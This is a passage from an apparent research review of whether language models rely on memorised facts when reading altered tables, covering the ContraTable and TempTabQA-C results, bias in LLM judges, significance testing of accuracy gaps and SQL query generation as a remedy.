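| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.00 | 10.13 | 18.92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.64 | 20.25 | 10.81 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | −1.64 | 20.26 | 14.87 |
| Gemma-4-E2B-it | 4.91 | 31.64 | 12.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.67 | 43.04 | 9.46 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 14.76 | 29.11 | 8.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16.39 | 13.92 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 11.47 | 2.54 | 5.41 |
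| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.39 | −1.27 | 0.00 |
| Average | 8.20 | 17.60 | 8.65 |

At Level 1, GPT-5.4-Mini answered every question correctly in both versions. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did slightly better with the false data because it missed one question about the original. It had found the right cell, but it took the question to be whether the word "confederation" appeared there and answered no. So the better models can report a false capital when they only have to find it. This rules out the simplest form of the memory view, in which a familiar fact always overrides the table.

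Wang and Liu argue for a more careful version of this view, in which models fall back on familiar knowledge when the table becomes harder to use. At Level 2, GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy fell from 94.94% on the original database to 84.81% on the counterfactual one, and at Level 3 it fell from 77.03% to 58.11%. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, had almost no gap at Level 1, but its accuracy fell from 89.87% to 69.62% at Level 2.

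The weaker models' Level 1 results may be better evidence for memory than Wang and Liu suggest. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88.52% on the original questions and 68.85% on the counterfactual ones. These questions need no joins, and a false capital is no harder to copy than a true one. A model that could find the cell in the original table should usually find it in the edited one, so the drop probably means that the familiar value interfered or that memory had supplied some of the original answers. Either would support the memory view. The main doubt is whether the two questions in each pair are equally hard, since they may name different players or countries.

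### Explanations that cite real-world facts

Accuracy alone can't show where a wrong answer came from, so Wang and Liu also read the models' explanations for answers that changed between the two databases. They report that in many cases the model justified its answer with real-world knowledge instead of the values in the table, and that this was especially clear at Level 3.

The model's explanations are the most direct evidence for memory in the paper. If the table lists Tokyo as Kenya's capital and the model explains that Olunga's country is Kenya, whose capital is Nairobi, it is unlikely to have misread the row. The table no longer links Kenya to Nairobi, so the model must have got that link from somewhere else.

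Wang and Liu write "many" but don't report how many explanations they read or what share cited outside facts, so readers can't tell whether memory accounts for most of the gap or a small part of it. Also, the model writes its explanation after its answer, so the explanation may justify an answer it reached in some other way. For example, a model that picked Nairobi from the wrong row could still explain the choice by stating that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. Wang and Liu also looked only at answers that changed. Explanations for the original questions might cite real-world facts just as often, but nobody would notice because the facts match the table.

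### Does the gap grow with difficulty?

Wang and Liu conclude that the gap grows from direct lookup (Level 1) to joins (Level 2) to temporal reasoning (Level 3), but it rises steadily in only one of their ten models, GPT-5.4-Mini. The gap grows from Level 1 to Level 2 in seven models, but it also shrinks from Level 2 to Level 3 in seven. The average gap more than doubles from Level 1 to Level 2, then falls almost to its Level 1 value at Level 3.

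The stronger models fit the claim somewhat better. All five that scored above 90% on the original Level 1 questions had a larger gap at Level 3 than at Level 1. So the table supports the claim that the gap is usually larger with joins than with lookup, at least for models that can do both, but not the claim that it rises steadily with difficulty.

Wang and Liu acknowledge that the trend is uneven and suggest that weaker models have less accuracy to lose on the hardest questions. This is true of some of them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored only 29.73% on the original Level 3 questions, so its gap could not have exceeded 30 points. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model not trained to follow instructions, scored zero at Level 2 and Level 3, so its gaps there are meaningless.

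Low starting accuracy doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored almost the same on the original questions at both levels, 94.94% and 94.59%, and its gap still didn't grow. It lost five questions at Level 2 and four at Level 3, so the difference between the two gaps means little. Another way to account for starting accuracy is to calculate the share of its correct answers that each model lost. Qwen3.5-9B lost 23% at Level 2 and 16% at Level 3, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 55% and 23%. Of the nine models for which this share can be calculated, all but GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemma-4-E4B-it still lost a larger share at Level 2.

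### Why Level 3 may hide part of the gap

Some Level 3 questions, such as Wang and Liu's question about continents, have yes/no answers, which often stay the same after the edit. A model can also get them right by luck. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the smallest model, scored 10.13% on the original Level 2 questions but 28.38% at Level 3. Level 3 is harder, so the higher score suggests that some of its answers are easier to guess. Scoring the explanations should catch some lucky answers, but it depends on a language model's judgement.

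Models can also reach right answers from wrong facts. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models up-to-date facts to replace ones they had wrong, then asked questions that required linking several facts. Some models often got the right answer without following the facts they needed. Feng and colleagues suggest that many of these cases are coincidences. For example, a model asked where the president's spouse was born might use a former president instead of the current one and still be right, because both presidents' spouses were born in the same place. Such coincidences are much more likely when there are only two possible answers.

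Level 3 questions may also depend less on the edited cells. Many of them begin with transfer and game-event records, which ContraTable leaves unedited. If a model picks the wrong transfer when it works out a player's club, it may fail with both databases, which adds nothing to the gap. A question that only counted a player's transfers would have the same answer in both databases. Wang and Liu don't say how many Level 3 answers depend on an edited value, so we can't correct for this.

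Experiments with prose don't settle the matter either. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) replaced every fact in multi-step questions with an invented one, which alone lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 59.08% to 50.86%. After misleading passages were added too, scores fell as the chains of facts grew longer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 22.80% on two-step questions and 12.84% on four-step ones. Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes do more damage on longer chains. But longer chains are harder with true facts too, and without scores for the original questions at each length, the figures can't show that the gap between original and altered questions grew.

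Tighidet and colleagues report matched scores for different kinds of question, although their invented names replace familiar facts instead of contradicting them. For eight of their nine models, accuracy fell further on questions that required an inference than on questions the passage answered directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 9.6 points on the inference questions and 3.1 on the direct ones. Arithmetic questions also require more than finding a fact, but accuracy on them fell more than on simple retrieval questions in five models and less in four. The size of the fall seems to depend more on the kind of reasoning a question requires than on whether it requires any.

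### Why joins might bring memory in

The jump from Level 1 to Level 2 still needs an explanation. A question that joins two tables can depend on two edited values, which gives the model two chances to go wrong, but this can't account for much of the jump in the better models. At Level 1, Qwen3.5-9B answered 60 original questions and 59 counterfactual ones correctly, a loss of under 2%. With two such steps in a row, it would lose 3% to 4% of its correct answers, but at Level 2 it lost 23%. GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing at Level 1 and 11% at Level 2.

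Following links between facts isn't necessarily too hard for a language model either. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, they followed chains of up to three facts at least 94% of the time. These models are much larger than most of those in ContraTable, so the result may not hold for a model with 2 billion parameters. But GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3.5-9B answered about 90% or more of the original Level 2 questions correctly, which suggests they could also do the joins, unless memory helped them.

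Memory could plausibly explain the fall in accuracy. A Level 1 question about a capital names the country, but the Level 2 question about Michael Olunga's country doesn't, so a model can skip the join by remembering that he is Kenyan. Such shortcuts lead to the right answer on the original database but usually to the wrong one on the counterfactual database. The gap would then include both the accuracy gained from memory on the original and the accuracy lost to it after the edit.

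Another result from *ImplicitHop* suggests that models combine information from the prompt with memorized information. With chains of six facts under invented names, Kimi scored 29%, and the other two models did no better than chance. With real facts under real names, the three models scored between 36% and 71%. The prompt contained the necessary facts both times, so familiarity with the real facts probably raised the scores.

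A single fact from memory can also cause errors in the steps that follow it. Feng and colleagues traced their models' reasoning and found that 7.9–14.6% of all the facts, depending on the type of task, were points where a model first departed from the required facts. A further 7.6–32.2% went wrong after such a departure. But models departed from facts they already knew as well as from new ones, so conflict with memory can't have caused every failure.

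The jump could also have a cause other than memory. If ContraTable's edits left contradictions between tables, such as a club listed in one country but in another country's league, joins would produce a larger gap even in a model whose training data never mentioned the club.

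## The view that falling accuracy reflects unusual inputs and scoring

Replacing a true value with a false one makes the input more unusual. It also makes the reference answer contradict common knowledge, which can mislead an LLM judge. Sceptics of the view that models answer from memory argue that these effects, together with chance, could explain much of the drop in accuracy on counterfactual tables. Their main evidence is an experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, who expected a clear conflict between memory and input but found only a weak one.

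### Turning false data into sentences

Kochelka and colleagues started with questions that native speakers had written about local Czech and Slovak topics. A language model turned each question and its answer into *triples*, which state a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Kenya | capital | Nairobi". A triple holds about the same information as a table cell with its row and column names.

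The researchers then made two altered versions of the data. For the counterfactual version, they replaced subjects and objects at random with others of the same type, such as one date with another. For the fictional version, they used invented names and values, which can't contradict anything a model remembers.

Nine open models wrote a sentence or two from each set of triples in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The prompt told them to use only the triples and to keep every number and date. There were 912 sets with all three versions, which gave 32,832 outputs per version. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, judged how faithful each output was to its triples on a scale from 1 to 5:

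| Models | True data | Invented data | False data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Before rounding, false data lowered the average score by 0.049 points and invented data lowered it by 0.030. So more than half of the drop also appeared with data that contradicted nothing. Both differences are statistically reliable but tiny compared with the effect of language. The small models averaged 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian.

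False data also made the sentences sound less natural, lowering the fluency score by 0.071 points. This suggests that part of the difficulty was putting odd facts into words. Random swaps can produce very odd facts, such as the northernmost Czech national park being named "main railway station building in Prague".

However, a few serious errors would barely change the average. If the scores of 1.2% of outputs fell from 5 to 1 and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.049. For the same drop, about 5% of outputs would have to lose one point each. The result is therefore compatible with a few cases in which a model relied on memory instead of the data, and Kochelka and colleagues found some. Given a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year. It also rejected 1848 as the release year of an album by the singer Karel Kryl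 because Kryl had not yet been born.

If models often corrected data that looked wrong, telling them not to should raise their scores. Kochelka and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an instruction to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false. The average score fell by 0.012, and nearly half of the outputs matched the originals word for word. This counts against frequent correction, but the test wasn't very strong because the original prompt already told the models to use only the triples.

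### Did the models know the facts?

Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts partly because models were less likely to have seen them in training. This choice could explain why they found so little conflict.

They checked by asking each model to label the triples as true, false or fictional. The three small models scored 33–36%, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing, so they could hardly tell the versions apart. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 54.2%. ContraTable instead changes facts that most models know, such as the capitals of countries. The small penalty for false data about Czech and Slovak topics therefore doesn't show that the penalty would be small for a capital such as Nairobi.

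The larger models recognised more of the false data, which makes their results more informative, and their scores fell by only about 0.02 points. Medium-sized models even scored slightly higher on triples they had labelled false (4.80) than on triples they had labelled true (4.72). This comparison is rough because the two groups contain different triples, but the result is the opposite of what the memory view predicts. Only the small models did clearly worse on triples they had labelled false, and their labels were close to guesses.

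### When the judge knows better than the answer key

Kochelka and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, another large Chinese model, score the same outputs. With its scores, the penalty for false data was 0.177 points instead of 0.049, a difference that came entirely from the judges.

To decide which judge to trust, the researchers scored some outputs themselves. They measured each judge's agreement with their scores using *weighted kappa*, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. On the 540 outputs they had used to refine the judge's instructions, Kimi reached 0.712 and DeepSeek 0.555. On 108 new outputs, Kimi stayed at 0.711 but DeepSeek fell to 0.350. If they had used only DeepSeek, they could have reported a clear conflict between memory and data.

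Kimi was biased too. Its scores were higher than the human raters' for every kind of data, by 0.35 points for true data but only 0.16 for false data. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty in Kimi's scores. We can't simply subtract the difference from the penalty, because the researchers filled the human-rated sample with difficult outputs, on which judges can disagree more. But the penalty is too small to separate from Kimi's bias.

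The cause of that bias is less clear. When the researchers asked the judges which sentences came from false data, Kimi wrongly picked 44% of the sentences from true data. Neither judge was harsher than the humans on the sentences it considered false. So the bias doesn't seem to come from the judges recognising false statements and marking them down.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested judge bias more directly. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a sentence to mark, but replaced some reference answers with false ones. The judges only had to check whether the sentence matched the reference. One false reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A sentence naming Russell should have passed, but OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected it on the grounds that the correct answer was Shere Khan.

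On a set of real search questions, GPT-4o accepted about 95% of the sentences that matched the reference when the reference was true. It accepted 71.2% when the reference was false but plausible, and 26.8% when the reference was a random name or value of the same type. The bias almost disappeared when a false reference matched what the judge believed. This suggests that the judges understood the task but gave their own beliefs too much weight.

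A judge like this can create a counterfactual gap on its own. Suppose a model reads 100 original and 100 counterfactual tables perfectly. If the judge accepts 95 of the original answers and 71 of the counterfactual ones, the gap is 24 points, even though the model never answered from memory. A judge might also make the opposite error and accept "Nairobi" when the reference is Tokyo, which would shrink the gap. But when the false references were plausible, GPT-4o wrongly accepted the real-world answer only 3.4% of the time.

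Better instructions helped only partly. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference, the loss of accuracy shrank from 37.3 to 22.5 points with random replacements and from 13.0 to 11.2 with plausible ones. Using a newer judge, GPT-5, helped much more, with losses of 2.8 points for random replacements and 1.2 for plausible ones.

### How much could the judge matter in ContraTable?

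ContraTable's judge is GPT-4o, the model with this bias. Wang and Liu gave it the question, the model's response, and the reference answer with the table rows that support it. They checked its verdicts by hand, revised its instructions several times and checked again, but did not publish how often it agreed with them. They would need to report agreement separately for each half, because a judge can agree with humans on most answers and still score the counterfactual ones too harshly.

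ContraTable's own results limit how large the bias can be, at least for simple questions. GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite both scored 100% on the 61 counterfactual questions at Level 1, so GPT-4o accepted all of their answers. If GPT-4o accepted correct answers only 71.2% of the time, the chance of it accepting all 61 from one model would be about one in a billion. If it wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers, the chance would still be only about 4%. The supporting rows and the revised instructions probably help GPT-4o recognize correct answers.

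The judge could still be less reliable at Level 3, where explanations have more steps and may repeat several false facts. But to account for GPT-5.4-Mini's whole gap at that level, the judge would have to wrongly reject at least 14 correct answers out of 57, or about a quarter, which would be a large change from Level 1.

The judge marks the explanation as well as the answer, which could also widen the gap. A model might correctly answer Tokyo and add that Kenya's real capital is Nairobi. The judge may reject the answer if it treats the remark as a sign that the model didn't rely on the table. A program could test this by comparing only the short answers with the reference answers, but Wang and Liu don't report such a comparison.

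### When accuracy rises on altered tables

Some older models did better with false tables than with true ones, which memory of the true facts can't explain. Akhtar, Shankarampeta and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, tested models on 1,000 statements about numbers in tables. For each statement, there was a second table with two or more cells swapped, so that a statement the original table supported became false, or the reverse. These are three of the accuracies:

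| Model | Original tables | Altered tables |
|---|---|---|
| TAPAS, a Google model for tables | 59.71% | 86.21% |
| DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model | 43.23% | 67.24% |
| GPT-3.5, with two worked examples | 58.18% | 81.82% |

Akhtar and colleagues conclude from the first two results that the models were biased towards one verdict. Suppose the original tables support 30 of 100 statements and contradict the other 70. A model that always answers "supported" scores 30%. After the edits reverse every verdict, the same model scores 70% without reading the tables. DeBERTa's original score fits this explanation because it is below the 50% expected from guessing between two verdicts. TAPAS may also have benefited from the counterfactual examples in its earlier training.

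The same bias can create a gap that looks like memory. If the original tables support 70 of the 100 statements, the accuracy of the model that always answers "supported" falls from 70% to 30%. These models are now of historical interest, but the problem can affect any test with yes/no questions, including those in ContraTable. Researchers can rule it out by balancing the correct answers in both versions or by reporting accuracy separately for "yes" and "no". Wang and Liu do neither in their published results.

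### Four questions or fourteen

Chance can also produce a gap in accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that results from question-and-answer tests of language models usually lack error bars. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on a widely used knowledge test and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were too small to rule out chance. ContraTable's accuracies also lack error bars.

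Level 3 has 74 questions, so each is worth 1.35 percentage points. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70 original questions and 66 counterfactual ones correctly, a net loss of four questions, or 5.40 points. GPT-5.4-Mini fell from 57 correct answers to 43, a net loss of 14 questions, or 18.92 points.

Whether such a drop in accuracy could be chance depends on how many answers changed in each direction. A *loss* is a pair in which the model is right on the original question and wrong on the counterfactual one, and a *gain* is the reverse. Pairs that the model gets right both times or wrong both times carry no information about a difference, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains. The standard method for such data is McNemar's test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the exact form, also known as a sign test, which treats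 each changed answer like a coin toss, equally likely to be a loss or a gain if the edit made no difference.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if only chance were at work. With n losses and no gains, it is

p = 2 × (1/2)^n

The factor of 2 accounts for the equally surprising case of n gains and no losses. Gemini's four losses and no gains give p = 0.125, so chance could easily explain its gap. GPT-5.4-Mini had fourteen losses and no gains, which gives p ≈ 0.0001, so chance is very unlikely to explain its gap.

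But Wang and Liu publish only the totals, and a net loss of 14 could also be 19 losses and 5 gains. More changes in both directions mean that the answers are less stable, which makes the same net loss weaker evidence. The number of gains does have a limit, since a model can gain only on questions it got wrong the first time. Gemini missed four original questions and GPT-5.4-Mini missed 17:

| Model, Level 3 | Losses | Gains | p-value |
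|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fewest possible gains | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, most possible gains | 8 | 4 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, fewest possible gains | 14 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, some gains | 19 | 5 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, most possible gains | 31 | 17 | 0.06 |

Gemini's gap could therefore be due to chance, whatever the missing numbers are. GPT-5.4-Mini's gap is probably real. The last row holds only if, once the facts were false, the model correctly answered every question it had first missed and missed more than half of those it had first answered correctly.

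Some of the Level 2 gaps are too large for the missing numbers to matter. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 71 correct answers to 55. It had missed only eight original questions, so at worst it gained 8 and lost 24, which still gives p ≈ 0.007. The worst-case p-values for Gemma-4-E4B-it, Gemma-4-E2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are also below 0.01. So chance can't explain the Level 2 results as a whole.

Chance is a bigger problem for the claim that the gap grows with difficulty. GPT-5.4-Mini is the one model that fits this claim, and its net loss rises only from 8 of 79 questions at Level 2 to 14 of 74 at Level 3. Even if there were no gains at either level, a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

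A low p-value doesn't identify the cause of a gap. A biased judge, contradictions between the edited tables or a harder set of names could all produce losses too consistent to be chance. Agreement between the ten models doesn't identify the cause either, because they all answered the same questions about the same edited database, and the same judge scored them. A flaw in the questions, the database or the judge would affect all ten models.

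### Copying a fact and reasoning with it

Defenders of the memory view can reply that turning triples into sentences is too easy to reveal much. The model only has to restate the facts it is given, as in a Level 1 lookup, where GPT-5.4-Mini had no gap either. Memory may matter more when a model has to combine several facts. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave models problems that required linking facts under a false assumption, and found that the models often relied on stored knowledge alone.

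Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, compared easier and harder tasks using the same facts. They asked each model about each fact in several ways and kept only those on which its answers were consistent. This avoids the main weakness of the Czech and Slovak data. They then gave the model passages that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. One implausible passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

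Contradictions made little difference when models had to copy out the sentence that answered a question, and some models did slightly better with the implausible passages. But every model was less accurate when it had to answer from the passage, which often required some inference. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that matched its beliefs, even though its instructions were to use only the passage.

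The questions were multiple choice, so a biased judge can't explain this gap. Sun and colleagues chose that format after finding that GPT-4o's own knowledge affected its marking. In one case, a passage claimed that people can treat a toothache at home with remedies including motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer was "Yes". Because the advice was dangerous, GPT-4o rejected a response that followed the passage. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's kappa with human raters was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

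Strangeness could still explain part of the 31 points, since a passage about a dance party on Phobos is odd as well as false. The results for Mistral-7B, a small model, are harder to explain this way. Its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 38.2% with implausible contradictions and to 28.5% with plausible ones. If strangeness were the main problem, the implausible passages should have lowered accuracy more. However, in a separate test of how strictly to word the instructions, the same model did better with plausible contradictions (57.5%) than with passages that matched its beliefs (44.8%). Sun and colleagues don't explain this reversal, so Mistral's results are weak evidence for either side.

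Kulkarni and colleagues found accuracy gaps on tables even when they scored answers by exact match, without a judge. Unusual inputs could still lower accuracy under any scoring method. A better control for that is the set of questions whose answers stay the same after the edit.

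## The view that models should write queries and never see the values

Proponents of the memory view and their critics disagree about why language models are less accurate when they read altered tables. Kulkarni and colleagues would rather have the model write a query from the schema, so that it never sees the values and can't replace them with remembered ones.

### Why an edit should make no difference

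Editing the values leaves the question and the schema unchanged, so the model should write the same query. A correct query gives the right answer with both versions of the tables, as the one about the capital of Michael Olunga's country did. A faulty query usually gives a wrong answer with both. A gap in accuracy can appear only when a faulty query happens to work on one version. For example, a question might ask for all the events in which an athlete won medals, and the query might return only the first. The answer is right if the athlete won medals in only one event, but wrong if an edit adds a second.

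When both versions of the table come with the same questions, the counterfactual gap should be close to zero by design. A small gap shows that the method keeps the edited values away from the model, but not that the model reasons well.

Kulkarni and colleagues also expect queries to be easier to check line by line than answers in prose. Another benefit they expect is that the prompt stays the same length however large the table is.

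### TempTabQA-C: medals in a database

To compare query generation with direct prompting, Kulkarni and colleagues built TempTabQA-C, a set of more than 200,000 questions about athletes. A program takes the facts from Wikipedia infoboxes and stores them in five tables:

| Table | Contents |
|---|---|
| Athlete | name |
| PersonalInformation | year, month and day of birth |
| Tournament | a competition the athlete took part in, such as the Olympic Games |
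| Format | an event within the competition, such as the 100 m freestyle |
| Medal | type, year and location |

Even counting one athlete's gold medals takes three joins, because each medal belongs to an event, each event to a tournament, and each tournament to an athlete.

The questions come from templates with gaps for names, tournaments and medal types, and a program computes each answer with SQL. These examples show the three levels of difficulty:

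- **Easy:** How many formats has Michael Phelps played?
- **Medium:** At what age did Michael Phelps win his most recent Olympic silver medal?
- **Hard:** What is the shortest time span within which Michael Phelps won gold, silver and bronze medals in the same format?

The program calculates ages by subtracting the year of birth from the year of the tournament, which can penalise a model for using accurate outside knowledge. The fencer Áron Szilágyi was born in January 1990, and his infobox lists a gold medal under "2020 Tokyo", so the reference answer for his age would be 30. The Tokyo Games took place in 2021, when he was 31. A model that accounts for the delay would be marked wrong even though the table contains only true facts.

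Kulkarni and colleagues mainly compare the 578 original test questions with the 699 counterfactual ones. They also compare small tables, which average 54 words, with large ones, which average 349.

It is less clear how they made the counterfactual data. The paper states only that the questions "modify specific facts", while the project page by Kulkarni and colleagues mentions swaps of "names, ages, or medal counts". Their slides show an original and a counterfactual table side by side, but not the rules for turning one into the other. None of these sources explains how the edits avoid contradictions.

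### Smaller gaps with SQL

Kulkarni and colleagues tested several forms of direct prompting and two forms of query generation. Some prompts contained a fixed set of worked examples, and others contained examples chosen for their similarity to the question. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with exact-match accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

| Method | GPT-4o original | GPT-4o counterfactual | Gap | Gemini original | Gemini counterfactual | Gap |
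|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 25.09 | 12.16 | 12.93 | 19.90 | 13.45 | 6.45 |
| Table, fixed examples | 56.57 | 42.35 | 14.22 | 52.91 | 39.92 | 12.99 |
| Table, similar examples | 58.13 | 40.92 | 17.21 | 53.48 | 44.19 | 9.29 |
| Table, chain-of-thought | 69.90 | 48.50 | 21.40 | 66.46 | 55.75 | 10.71 |
| Table, generated program | 56.40 | 47.07 | 9.33 | 53.83 | 46.20 | 7.63 |
| SQL, fixed examples | 65.22 | 60.94 | 4.28 | 59.08 | 55.52 | 3.56 |
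| SQL, similar examples | 71.63 | 68.67 | 2.96 | 65.29 | 65.13 | 0.16 |

The first row is a closed-book baseline, in which GPT-4o answered without a table. It got about a quarter of the original questions right, so it either knew some of the facts or guessed well. It also got 12.16% of the counterfactual questions right, but it must have guessed those answers by luck or the edits must have left them unchanged.

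SQL's advantage is mostly on the counterfactual questions. GPT-4o's best SQL score was less than 2 points above its chain-of-thought score on the original questions, but about 20 points above it on the counterfactual ones. One would expect this if direct prompting got some help from memory on the original questions.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and current models are far stronger, so these numbers are a poor guide to the size of the gaps today. Wang and Liu plan a similar comparison on ContraTable.

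Query generation also depends on the model's ability to write SQL. Without worked examples, GPT-4o's accuracy with SQL was 49.31% on the original questions, lower than the 53.46% it scored when it could read the table. Choosing examples similar to the question raised the SQL score to 71.63%. Because the questions come from templates, a similar example may already contain most of the query, so the model has little to change except the name.

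Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, did worse writing SQL than reading the tables. With similar examples, it scored 25.09% on the original questions with SQL and 37.54% when it read the tables. Its SQL gap between original and false data was only 4.20 points, but a small gap doesn't make a system reliable when it gets three quarters of its answers wrong.

Hiding the values helps with some errors unrelated to memory. In one example, the table for the swimmer Emma Weyant lists one gold medal and three bronzes. Asked whether she has more bronze than gold medals, the model counted them correctly but answered no. In another, it said the sprinter Yohan Blake won his first medal in Beijing in 2006, overlooking two golds from 2005. Queries that compare the counts and find the earliest year avoid these mistakes.

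### Did step-by-step reasoning widen the gap?

*Chain-of-thought* prompting makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Compared with fixed examples, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 13.33 points on the original questions but only 6.15 on the counterfactual ones, so the gap between them grew from 14.22 to 21.40 points. Judging the methods by the gap alone would favor fixed examples, even though chain-of-thought prompting produced more correct answers to the counterfactual questions.

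Chain-of-thought doesn't generally make models more dependent on memory, at least in this test. A supporter of the memory view could argue that each extra step gives the model another chance to bring in a remembered fact, but the other models don't show a consistent pattern. Chain-of-thought helped Gemini 1.5 Pro slightly more on the counterfactual questions, so its gap shrank from 12.99 to 10.71 points. The gap grew from 10.92 to 14.06 points for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and hardly changed for Llama 3.1 70B, from 16.25 to 16.80.

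By contrast, generated programs narrowed GPT-4o's gap to 9.33. In this method, the model reads the table and copies the values it needs into a Python program, which does the calculation. The score on the original tables was almost the same as with fixed examples, but the score on the counterfactual tables was nearly 5 points higher. The model can still miscopy a value or write in a remembered one, whereas an SQL query fetches the value from the database.

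### The two sets of questions don't match

The original and counterfactual sets are different sizes, so at least 121 counterfactual questions have no matching original question. Some of the gap could come from one set being harder than the other.

The SQL results give a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from question difficulty. A model that writes a query without seeing the edited values should do equally well on the original and edited tables if the questions are equally hard. With fixed examples, GPT-4o's gap was 4.28 points when it wrote SQL and 14.22 points when it answered directly. If the SQL gap reflects a difference in difficulty, about 10 points of the direct gap need another explanation.

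With similar examples, seven of the eight models that Kulkarni and colleagues tested had SQL gaps between 0.16 and 4.20 points, all in the same direction. This suggests that the original questions were slightly easier, although any one model's gap could be due to chance. If each question counts as an independent trial, the 95% range around GPT-4o's 2.96-point gap runs from about −2 to 8 points.

The remaining model, Code Llama, scored 23.53% on the original questions and 40.06% on the counterfactual ones. It did 16.53 points better on the counterfactual questions, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe the result as a weakness with counterfactual data. Memory of the true facts can't explain a difference in this direction. The counterfactual set probably contains more questions of a kind that Code Llama could write queries for.

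But questions that are equally hard to answer with SQL may not be equally hard to answer by reading the table. With fixed examples, GPT-4o's accuracy with direct prompting fell from 71.11% on small tables to 46.84% on large ones, while its accuracy with SQL fell only from 73.57% to 70.63%. If the counterfactual set had more large tables, accuracy on it would therefore drop much more with direct prompting than with SQL, even if the model remembered nothing about the athletes. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how many large tables each set contains. Table size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o's counterfactual score of 42.35% is lower than its score on large tables.

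A cleaner test would use both methods on the same questions about both versions of each table. The SQL scores would show whether the edits had damaged the database, and the direct scores would show the effect of letting the model see the values.

### Values that the query needs

Hiding every value from the model is hard in practice because queries contain values too. To count gold medals in TempTabQA-C, a query has to look for "MedalGold", because that is how the database records them. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore list the three medal types in the prompt. They also include a few sample rows, so their method isn't strictly limited to the schema. These rows show how the data is written and would rarely contain the answer.

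A model that doesn't know how a database records something may write its own guess into the query. *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) gives the example of a query that looks for "USA" in a database that stores "United States", which runs but finds nothing. To avoid this, DeepEye-SQL searches the database for relevant values and shows them to the model before it writes the query. The model therefore does see some of the data, though mainly to get the search terms right.

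Memory can also supply a whole step of the query. Suppose a model answers the question about the capital of Olunga's country with this query:

```
SELECT capital
FROM Country
WHERE name = 'Kenya';
```

The query relies on the remembered fact that Olunga is Kenyan, so it gives a wrong answer if someone edits his country_id. Hiding the values therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for a model to use remembered facts.

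SQL is also not always the best choice for messy data. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) compared SQL with Python on 145 questions about real-world data. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.241 with SQL and 0.545 with Python, and GPT-4o scored 0.145 and 0.303. The SQL queries more often contained syntax errors or used the wrong columns. This is a reason to doubt SQL in particular, not the idea of having a program calculate the answer.

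### A familiar test and a new one

Even if a model hasn't memorized the values, it may have memorized the query. Spider, the best-known test of query writing, has been public since 2018. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) notes that Spider's training and test questions use different databases, so a model has to handle an unfamiliar schema. This separation works for a model trained only on Spider's training questions, but it doesn't help if a language model has already been trained on web pages that contain the test questions and their answers.

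In *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of contamination in OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They built a test called Termite, with 202 questions about 10 handmade databases, and compared it with Spider's validation set, which has 1,035 questions about 20 databases. To keep Termite out of future training data, they distribute it encrypted, along with the password.

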